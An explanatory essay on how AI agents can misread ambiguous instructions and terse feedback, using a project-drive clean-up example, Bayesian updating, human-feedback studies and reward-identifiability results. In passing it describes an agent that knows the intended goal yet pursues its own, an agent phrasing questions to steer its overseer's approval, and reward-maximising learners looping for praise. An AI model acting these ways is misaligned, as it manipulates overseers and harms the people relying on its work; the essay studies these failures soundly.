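# Ambiguous instructions and the limits of asking: how an AI can fail to learn what its principals want

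## What does an AI have to work out when it is given an instruction?

An AI system faces goal ambiguity when an instruction, or feedback on its work, fits more than one goal. People who delegate work to each other often have the same problem, and mostly resolve it with shared habits and a quick question. It matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system. An agent may make many small decisions between one human message and the next, and each depends on a guess about what the person wanted.

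Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of delegation. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI acts and whose wishes it should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which the company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three main kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. The model should also weigh the interests of others in the conversation, but they are not principals. An overseer watches the AI's work and gives it feedback. The overseer is often a principal too, though a company may put one person in charge of the task and another in charge of watching. The intended goal is what the principals want done, as distinct from the words or signals they gave.

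### One instruction, three goals

Suppose that a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old project drive". The phrase is loose in more than one place. "Old" may describe the drive or the projects on it, and "clear out" may mean emptying or just tidying. At least three goals fit:

- (A) free space on the drive;
- (B) archive the projects that have finished;
- (C) remove duplicate files.

The agent begins by moving large files from finished projects to cheap storage. The manager, who is also the overseer, looks in and types "keep going". The next file is large as well, but it belongs to a live project. Under A the agent should move it. Under B it should leave the file alone. (Under C only one thing counts, which is whether the drive holds another copy.)

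The manager's instruction is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what the manager meant. "Keep going" is terse feedback, a signal without a reason, like "stop" or a thumbs-up. Every file so far was large and belonged to a finished project, so the manager may have approved for either reason.

One can write each goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. When the rule scores steps or states along the way, researchers call it a reward function. For A, the number could be the gigabytes free on the drive at the end; for B, the number of finished projects in the archive, minus a penalty for every live file moved with them; and for C, the number of surplus copies removed. An agent that does not know which of these functions it should serve has specification uncertainty. This differs from ordinary uncertainty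 about the world, because the agent may know the size, owner and date of every file on the drive and still not know which function applies.

Probabilities express how unsure the agent is about A, B and C. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives them before it receives a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. "Keep going" is a piece of evidence, so it should change the agent's probabilities.

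The agent cannot simply choose the action with the best average score across the three goals, because the result depends on the units used to score each goal. Suppose that moving the live file frees 40 gigabytes, a gain of 40 under A, and incurs one penalty point under B. An agent that thought B nine times as likely as A would still move the file, since a tenth of 40 is more than nine tenths of 1. If the space were counted in terabytes, the agent would not move it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared choosing between candidate utility functions to aggregating votes, where a similar difficulty arises in deciding how much weight to give each voter.

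An agent that thoroughly optimises the wrong function can do serious damage. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on systems that optimise a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The score for A contains no term for whether a project is live, so an agent that maximises it will remove every live project from the drive if removing each one frees a little more space.

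### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the manager meant B, and the next morning the live project's file is in slow storage and its team cannot work. The log records one wrong move but not the reason for it.

The agent may have misunderstood the goal and taken "clear out" to mean A, which would make moving the file correct. Or it may have known that the manager meant B and moved the file anyway, because its training had made it inclined to free up space. It may also have known that the manager meant B and tried to do it, but made a mistake, such as relying on an outdated list that marked the project as finished. A clarifying question to the manager about what the instruction meant would have prevented the misunderstanding. It would not have helped if the agent already knew what the manager meant and did not act on it, and it would not have corrected the list unless the conversation happened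 to turn to that project.

OpenAI (2025) used nearly the same case in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The company listed this under "misaligned goals", together with assistants whose aims are wrong to begin with and assistants that obey malicious instructions hidden in a website. It listed "execution errors" separately. This grouping is reasonable for a list of risks, since in all three cases of misaligned goals the assistant works towards the wrong thing. But it combines misunderstanding with bad aims, and asking the user a question fixes only misunderstanding. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), the October 2026 revision is coarser still, with a single category for failures that originate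 with the model. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep misaligned goals and execution errors separate.

An AI can misunderstand its operator without having a bad motive. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, if A goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake and is still aligned. In philosophers' terms, the definition requires only that A's aim be right *de dicto*, meaning that A aims at "whatever H wants" under that description. A's aim is still wrong *de re*, because the particular thing it is after, apples, is not what H wants.

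An agent that moves the live file because it sincerely believes the manager wanted space is like the apple buyer. Knowing more about the manager would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The same applies to deciding whether to ask. Christiano expected an aligned AI to consider how important the choice is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. He allowed that it could misjudge this too, for example by failing to see when it may interrupt, so a well-meaning agent could act on a wrong guess without checking it.

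Some researchers object to such a narrow use of the word "alignment" because it classes hard and pressing problems, such as helping people to understand their own values, as matters of competence, which makes them look less urgent. This objection is about priorities, so one can accept it and still keep the distinction. Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. The objective it was trained on is a poor guide to what it is trying to do, just as reproductive fitness, for which evolution optimised humans, is a poor guide to what humans are trying to do. He thought "what H wants" was harder to pin down than "trying".

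### How this became a research question

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens with a very capable system told to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The people who set the task presumably wanted a cure without any of this, but they did not say so.

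Soares argued that a machine clever enough to cure cancer might understand its makers' intentions and still have no motive to carry them out, unless they had built it to. Humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The value learning problem is therefore how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and also acts on what it has learned.

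Soares doubted that programmers could avoid the learning half by writing the goal out in full, because if they forbid one bad route, the system takes the nearest one still open. He also considered letting the system learn from examples that people have labelled as good or bad, and retold an old machine learning parable to show the difficulty. Researchers train a program to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. It does very well on the training pictures but fails on new ones. The training pictures with tanks were all taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. The project drive presents a similar difficulty, since large files and finished projects go together in the manager's "keep going".

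As a safeguard, he proposed that the system identify which possibly relevant features its examples leave open and ask its operators about them. He called this ambiguity identification and left it as an open problem. A year later, Taylor et al. (2016) listed it first among the eight research topics in another MIRI agenda. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah described the wider "specification problem" as defining the behaviour people would want from an AI, leaving aside how the AI could compute it in practice.

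Later proposals often require an AI to learn less than the whole of human values. An AI that follows instructions needs to understand only what certain people want from it now, and in one version, "do what I mean and check", it confirms its interpretation before it acts. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith considers building AIs that follow instructions and then choosing instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. He is fairly optimistic about the second step, because sabotage, escape from the developer's computers or an attempt to take over the world would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instruction. That seems right for such cases, but it helps less with the drive example, where moving a live project's file does not flagrantly violate anything the manager said.

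Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving an AI a single overriding objective, which is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control it. An agent that helps its principals correct, redirect or stop it is usually called "corrigible". A corrigible agent might still move the wrong file, but it would keep the move easy to undo and make sure the manager could find out about it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published with the revised Model Spec in October 2026, gave as a reason for the revision that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions. The new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns equally against a model that follows instructions "only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Askell and Carlsmith ask for a reading that is neither too literal nor too liberal.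 They distinguish a principal's immediate desires (that certain files on the drive be removed) from the final goals behind them (a smaller storage bill, perhaps, or finished work that people can find again) and from background desiderata, which are unspoken standards such as not breaking anything a live team depends on. People might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out their final goals. An agent that asks the manager "what is this for?" may get an honest and complete-sounding answer, "the storage bill", that doesn't mention the live projects.

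### What asking requires

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but they also count it a fault to ask more than necessary in simple tasks. Whether asking clears up a misunderstanding depends on several things that colleagues easily take for granted when they talk.

The agent has to find a question whose answer depends on what the manager wants. "Shall I carry on?" is a poor one, because a manager who wants A and a manager who wants B could both say yes. They would give different answers to "Should I also move large files from projects that are still running?" But to ask that, the agent must already have noticed that the difference between running and finished projects might matter, and nothing in its work so far has forced it to notice.

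The agent then has to understand the answer. If the manager replies "no, just the dead stuff", "dead" could mean that a file's project has ended or that nobody has opened the file for a year. These are different tests, since a live project can hold plenty of files that nobody has opened for a year. The agent may be no closer to knowing which files the manager means.

Asking also works only if the manager has an answer to give. The manager may never have considered that an "old" drive could hold active projects, and may make up a policy on the spot because the agent asked for one. If the drive belongs to two departments, one may want to free the space while the other wants to keep the archive. Soares raised a deeper worry that operators may have poor insight into their own goals and criteria.

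Finally, the agent's way of choosing actions has to favour getting a true answer. An agent that favours free space does better by its own criteria if the manager says "move everything", and it can make that reply more likely by asking, "These files are slowing the drive down. Shall I move them?" Soares noted that banning the agent from influencing the operator would not solve this, since any question affects the person asked in some way.

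## How much does "keep going" tell an agent about the goal?

The agent on the project drive can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out how much "keep going" tells it about the goal. For each goal, the agent multiplies its prior by the probability that the manager would have typed "keep going" if that were the goal. It then scales the results so they add up to 1.

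Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for A (free space), 0.3 for B (archive finished projects) and 0.2 for C (remove duplicates). So far it has moved large files from finished projects, which fits A and B but not C. A careful overseer says "keep going" with probability 0.95 if the work fits the goal and 0.2 if it does not. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching one of these gives 0.475, 0.285 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.59 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.05 for C. An overseer who only glances at the screen might say "keep going" with probability 0.95 if the work fits and 0.9 if it does not.

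| Goal | Prior | After "keep going" from a careful overseer | After "keep going" from one who glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, free space | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| B, archive finished projects | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| C, remove duplicates | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

"Keep going" from the careful overseer nearly rules out C, while the same words from the overseer who only glances change almost nothing. The second overseer would have to say them about 29 times, each after a fresh glance, to make C as unlikely as the careful overseer does by saying them once.

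Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer the agent could mostly have predicted contains less. The response of the careful overseer, whether "keep going" or not, provides about 0.35 bits about the goal on average, while the response of the one who only glances provides about 0.005.

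The agent starts with about 1.5 bits of uncertainty. About half of it (0.72 bits) is about whether the goal is C, and the rest is about whether it is A or B if it is not C. Feedback on the work so far can reduce only the part about C. "Keep going" is equally likely under A and B, so the agent multiplies both probabilities by 0.95 and their ratio stays at 5 to 3. After a hundred careful repetitions, A is at 0.625 and B is at 0.375, which is the same ratio, so the agent has learned nothing about whether to move the live project's file. "Stop" would not have helped with this either, since it would raise C to 0.8 but leave the ratio of A to B unchanged.

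The ratio changes only when the overseer reacts to something on which A and B differ. If the agent moved the live file and the careful overseer still said "keep going", the odds would rise to about 8 to 1 in favour of A, but the agent would already have moved the file. For some pairs of goals, the available kind of feedback would never show which one the overseer wants.

### What the words leave open

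The calculation assumes that "keep going" is a judgment about whether the work fits the goal. The manager may have been approving something narrower, such as the choice of files, where they went or just the pace. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says feedback can be about several things, including a particular action, a mistaken guess at the goal, a general preference and the limits of acceptable help, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. A single remark can also contain both positive and negative feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a chat user who wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The researchers counted the opening as positive and the rest as negative, because the model had stopped too early.

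It is also unclear how far back the approval reaches. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to what they see, and the robot makes 6 to 24 more choices in that time. They therefore credited each piece of feedback to what the robot had done six steps earlier. They also gave the trainer a stronger reward that reached much further back than the ordinary one. A manager who looks in once an hour and says "keep going" has no such control, so the approval could refer to the last file or to the whole morning.

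The agent's next step may be something new, such as deleting the original files after copying them. "Keep going" probably doesn't permit this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether AI agents respect the limits of a permission. In their test conversations, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking, and the user accepts it only for certain situations. Each test pairs a later case inside those situations, where the agent should act, with one outside them, where it should ask. The researchers tried four models, each with six ways of remembering past conversations, and the best combination handled both cases correctly in 43% of pairs. The models were mostly small, fast ones, so this is weak evidence about the strongest agents.

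And the manager may not have looked at all. In that case "keep going" is equally likely under every goal, and the agent should not change its probabilities.

### A reward or a message

An agent can treat feedback as a reward to maximise or as a message from which to infer what the person wants. The Bayesian calculation treats it as a message. The two readings usually lead to the same behaviour for a single choice, but they can lead to different behaviour over several steps.

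*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a dog called Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. If Fido takes the biscuits as a sign that these are the right steps, he learns to walk home. If he only wants biscuits, he does better by walking forward, going back and walking forward again, without ever going in. Such a loop is a "positive reward cycle". A teacher who thought of feedback as an incentive would avoid creating one, so checking whether teachers create these loops can show how they think of feedback.

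In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched virtual dogs make 24 separate moves on a small grid and rated each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The dogs were meant to reach a house by a path and keep out of the garden. The researchers dropped one participant because of a technical error, and 36 of the other 39 gave ratings that contained at least one positive reward cycle. One six-step loop, up the path and back to the start through the garden, earned an average of 1.20 points, while the largest reward on the scale was worth 1 point.

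In a later experiment, 180 people interactively trained learning programs, some of which maximised reward while others inferred what the teacher wanted. People could teach the whole task to the programs that made inferences. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they tended to walk about on it collecting praise without entering the house, and their trainers did not reduce the praise to stop them. People do sometimes give less praise. When another group trained a dog that had performed perfectly for seven days, their praise had shrunk enough that the six-step loop no longer earned significantly more than zero, though they still praised the intermediate steps.

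Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

Programs that treat feedback as a message also learn better from real people. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the screen. Their program, SABL, used Bayes' rule to infer the intended behaviour and learned every response correctly in 53% of sessions. Two programs that turned feedback into numbers and chose the action with the best average did so in 17% and 19%.

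So the agent on the drive should probably read "keep going" as a message, but it still has to know what the manager means by it, and people use feedback differently. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in their first experiment by how they gave feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction. "Keep going" from a manager like those in the first group would mean that the agent had moved the right files, while from a manager like those in the second it would mean only that the agent had not yet touched anything it shouldn't.

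The meaning of feedback also depends on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

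The researchers proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, a reinforcement learning term for the result the agent can expect after taking the action minus the result it can expect from its usual behaviour. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is the situation and a the action. An agent that has been moving files at random may later hear "keep going" because it has improved, even though it is still moving some files it should leave alone. For that agent, the careful overseer's 0.2 would be too low.

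An agent that ignores all this can learn the opposite of what its trainer meant. MacGlashan and colleagues also trained their robot with an older method, TAMER, which treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how much reward an action deserves. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than the robot's estimate from the earlier bursts, so the estimated value of staying still fell below that of moving.

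### When the overseer says nothing

Overseers often give no feedback, and what their silence means depends on their habits. Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions from their volunteer studies by how people responded to right and wrong actions. In 93 sessions the trainer usually commented on both. In 125 the trainer usually rewarded right actions and let wrong ones pass without comment. In 6 the trainer did the reverse, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded to anything. The researchers had sought out people with experience of training dogs, who often work with rewards alone. Paid online workers training the same virtual dog usually commented on both much more often, in 151 of 178 sessions.

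Loftin and colleagues described each trainer by the probability of staying silent about an action the trainer thinks right, the probability of staying silent about one the trainer thinks wrong, and a small chance of misjudging the action. In one of their simulations, these were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05 for a trainer who mostly praised. If the manager of the project drive behaves the same way, the probability of silence is 0.14 when the work fits the goal and 0.86 when it does not. One silence then raises C from 0.2 to 0.61. With a manager who mostly objects, the probabilities are reversed and C falls to 0.04, so silence is about as informative as a careful "keep going". If the manager is equally likely to comment on good and bad work, silence changes nothing. The ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 in every case.

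The manager may also be silent because they are in a meeting and haven't seen the work. If the manager who mostly praises looks at the work only half the time, silence raises the probability of C to just 0.29.

An agent can try to learn the overseer's habits as it goes. I-SABL, an extension of SABL, does this by checking how often the trainer stayed silent in situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned every response in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version that ignored silence. In simulations with a trainer who mostly praised, a program given this information found the right behaviour in 65 steps on average, I-SABL took 69, and a program that ignored silence took 153. A program that wrongly assumed the trainer mostly objected failed in most runs, because it treated silence after a mistake as approval.

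Trainers' habits can also change during the work. Some trainers rewarded every correct action early on but only a few later, so silence was a bad sign at first and a neutral one by the end. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a further complication in data from chat services. A missing reaction does not imply that the user disliked the answer, and some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

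Chen and colleagues studied a particularly risky silence, in which the assistant proposes an arrangement and the user moves on without answering. When a matching case comes up weeks later, the agent should act if the user accepted the proposal and ask if the user ignored it. The best of the 24 combinations of model and memory did both correctly in 23% of pairs. Access to the full conversation hardly helped, with scores between 3% and 14%. When the researchers gave the models an explicit note of whether the user had accepted each proposal, DeepSeek-Flash rose from 7% to 41%, but a Gemini model stayed near zero. Losing the record of whether the user agreed therefore explains some of the failures, but some agents do not act on the record even when they have it.

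### Learning from reactions without reasons

Mistakes in reading feedback can compound if an agent trains on them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small language models that worked on simulated shopping or customer service tasks by day and retrained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set-up, the judge was a separate model that saw the user's request and reaction but not the result. An early version of this judge mistook polite remarks about failures for approval. A later version still made this mistake, and three of the five agents trained with it collapsed after their first night.

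Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict and abstains if not. For two weeks, four of five agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on true outcomes. Abstaining kept bad lessons out, but clear verdicts were too scarce to supply enough good ones, and by day 60 the four had fallen to about the level of agents that judged their own work.

A judge that relies on a user's reactions can't detect failures the user doesn't know about. In the customer service tasks, the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A manager who sees the agent's cheerful progress messages but never opens the drive also can't tell whether the agent has failed.

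Corrections without reasons are also hard to use. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) looks for explanations in what shoppers write, since purchases are rare and come late, but one of its categories is a rejection that gives no direction for improvement. Theories of learning from feedback sometimes assume that corrections are more informative than this. The proofs in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assume that when the agent makes a clear mistake, the user's correction contains enough information to identify the right action, which is rarely true of "stop" on its own.

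### What the overseer could have said

So far "keep going" has given the agent no evidence about whether the manager wants A or B, because a manager was equally likely to say it under either. But a manager who wanted B and had noticed the live projects might have written "keep going, but leave the live ones alone". Suppose such a manager would add the warning six times out of ten, while one who wanted A would have no reason to. A plain "keep going" then has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.38 under B, which raises the odds in favour of A from 5:3 to about 4:1.

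Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic inference. People constantly use it to learn from what a speaker left out. Here it also makes the agent much more willing to move the live file, because the agent assumes the manager knew there were live projects on the drive. If the manager did not know, the missing warning is not evidence.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal human, who simply acts on the goal, from a pedagogic human, who acts to teach it. They ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching. In their example, a robot tries to learn whether it may cross the grass by watching a person walk. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement,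 while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot then sees the human take the pavement, a literal robot that started from even odds should give a probability of two thirds to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if the human just happened to prefer the pavement that day.

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds for any task in which the human and the robot share the same payoff, U:

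U(pedagogic human, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pedagogic robot)

Each step of the proof follows from a definition. The pedagogic robot gives the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because that is what it means to teach the robot. The literal robot gives the best response to a literal human. Therefore, a robot that reads too much into a literal human never does better than one that reads too little into a pedagogic human. This ranking does not settle which robot to build, because a pedagogic robot could still do better on average if nearly everyone teaches deliberately.

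To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan reused data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty participants moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score points. Others knew that another person would watch their moves, apply what they learned to a new grid and earn them a bonus. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward function at least as well as the pedagogic one, although the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant.

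One reason is that people taught less consistently than the model assumed. Only 70% of the people who were trying to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified. The evidence comes from moves on a coloured grid, and people may be more predictable when they choose words.

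A more accurate model of the person does not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's moves better, but its guesses about the goal did not improve. They also proved that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. Predicting an action from a known goal is different from inferring the goal from the action, which depends on how likely the action is under each goal compared with the others. A model that gives "keep going" a 95% probability whatever the manager's goal may predict the next message very well and still not help the agent decide what to do with the live file.

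## Why can more feedback fail to single out the intended goal?

Any number of further approvals of the same kind would have left the odds between A and B at 5 to 3. A goal is unidentifiable when no amount of the available kind of evidence could distinguish it from the alternatives. Several mathematical results show how easily this happens.

The oldest example comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and infers the expert's reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. Suppose the program watches the manager clear a drive by hand. A reward function fits if, at each step, no other action would have led to more expected reward than the manager's. One that gives zero for everything fits, because no action leads to more reward than any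 other, so the program can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the manager cares what happens to the drive. The correct reward function with all its numbers doubled also fits, and usually so do many others.

Some of these reward functions differ only in scale, which affects no choice. Others would call for different actions, but only in situations the program has not seen, so the natural remedy is to vary the situation. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the program chooses the environments in which it watches the expert. If it can set any rule for how actions lead to outcomes, it needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. On the drive, one test folder could help tell A from B if it held large files from live projects and small files from finished ones. A manager who wanted A would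 move the large files, while one who wanted B would move the small ones.

However, even varied feedback may not be enough to identify the goal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts in different environments reveal the reward function up to a constant. It also proves that no number of experts is enough when the environment contains exogenous variables, which change independently of the expert's actions, as the price of storage might.

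### A goal and a way of choosing

The remedy also assumes that the expert chooses well. Real managers hurry, forget and misjudge, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about what a person wants without assuming anything about how that person chooses.

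They represented the person's way of choosing as a planner, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. To set aside any shortage of data, they assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer or in new situations would add nothing.

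Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. Behaviour by itself therefore excludes no goal. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some goal it can't exclude would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

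One might reply that the observer should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits will produce the behaviour once someone applies the planner to the reward function, which takes very little code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But it also takes very little code to turn the behaviour into a fitting pair, and there are at least three ways to do it:

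| How the manager chooses | What the manager wants |
|---|---|
| Rationally: always takes the action with the highest score | One point for doing whatever the manager in fact does |
| Anti-rationally: always takes the action with the lowest score | Minus one point for doing whatever the manager in fact does |
| Indifferently: acts the same way whatever the goal | Nothing, since every action scores zero |

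These pairs are all close to the simplest possible, and none would help an agent serve the manager. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured this and did not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include effects like this.

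Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing both parts of the correct pair gives a person who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as the original person pursued the real one well. The behaviour is the same, and the description is only about two minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a manager who wants a tidy archive from one who hates archives and always does the opposite of what they want. Measuring complexity in a programming language that made the correct pair very short to write would solve this, but designing that language would require already knowing the correct pair.

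Such ties are harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. Data can never change the relative probability of the two, but either can be used to make predictions. An agent that serves the manager also pursues the goal it infers, by its own means, and would wreck the archive if it took the reversed goal seriously.

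People infer each other's wishes all the time and mostly agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. The goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by examining how she reached the decision, if the observer knew what the steps in her reasoning stood for.

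Programmers can supply such assumptions to a machine. The usual one is that people choose somewhat randomly, but make a mistake less often the worse it is for them. This works for careless slips but not for habits. If a manager always overlooks the last folder because it is off the bottom of the screen, a program with this assumption will infer that the manager wants that folder left alone, and will become more confident with each repetition.

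### An overseer who may not be looking

The same problem arises with "keep going", which could come from an attentive manager who wants A or an inattentive one who wants C. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the manager checks the work carefully or doesn't look at all. A careful manager says "keep going" with the same probabilities as before, and one who never looks says it with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does. The agent keeps moving large files from finished projects, and the manager says "keep going" each time.

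The approvals soon rule out a careful manager who wants C, but not a manager who wants C and isn't looking. The probability of C therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and stays there, however many approvals follow. The probability that anyone is checking also falls, from 0.5 to 0.44, because unbroken approval is slightly more likely when the manager isn't checking.

The agent could break this tie by proposing something no manager would want, such as deleting this month's payroll, and seeing whether the manager objects. If the manager says "stop", the probability of C drops to just over 1%. But this test only works because the agent has assumed that nobody wants the payroll deleted, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The odds of A to B are still 5 to 3, since a careful manager would object under either.

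### Which differences matter?

An agent doesn't need to find the true reward function if all the remaining candidates lead to the same decisions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalised this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treated a data source as a function *f* that turns a reward function into evidence. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), even unlimited data from that source can't distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. They treated the use of the reward function, such as finding the best policy, as another function *g*. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂) whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂).

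| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| What a perfect expert would do in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| What an expert would do who errs less when errors cost more | Shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible results of one action |
| Exact total scores for complete runs | Shaping that cancels out over a run, and steps no run can reach |
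| Noisy comparisons between stretches of work of any length | Only steps that can never happen |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | Also the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |

Shaping adds points for entering a promising state and takes them back on leaving it. The shaped reward is *R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where *R* is the original reward, action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, Φ gives each state a number, and γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting state, which is the same for every plan, so the differences in total reward between plans don't change.

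Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in value to the overseer. An overseer who chooses one result 51% of the time barely prefers it, while one who chooses it 99% of the time strongly prefers it. Inferring the strength of a preference this way requires the overseer to repeat each comparison many times and to make mistakes that exactly match the assumed statistical pattern.

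Most of what these sources don't settle is harmless if the agent only needs the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show only which result is better, and an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better. Not knowing the scale is harmless only if the agent has settled on one goal instead of averaging over several.

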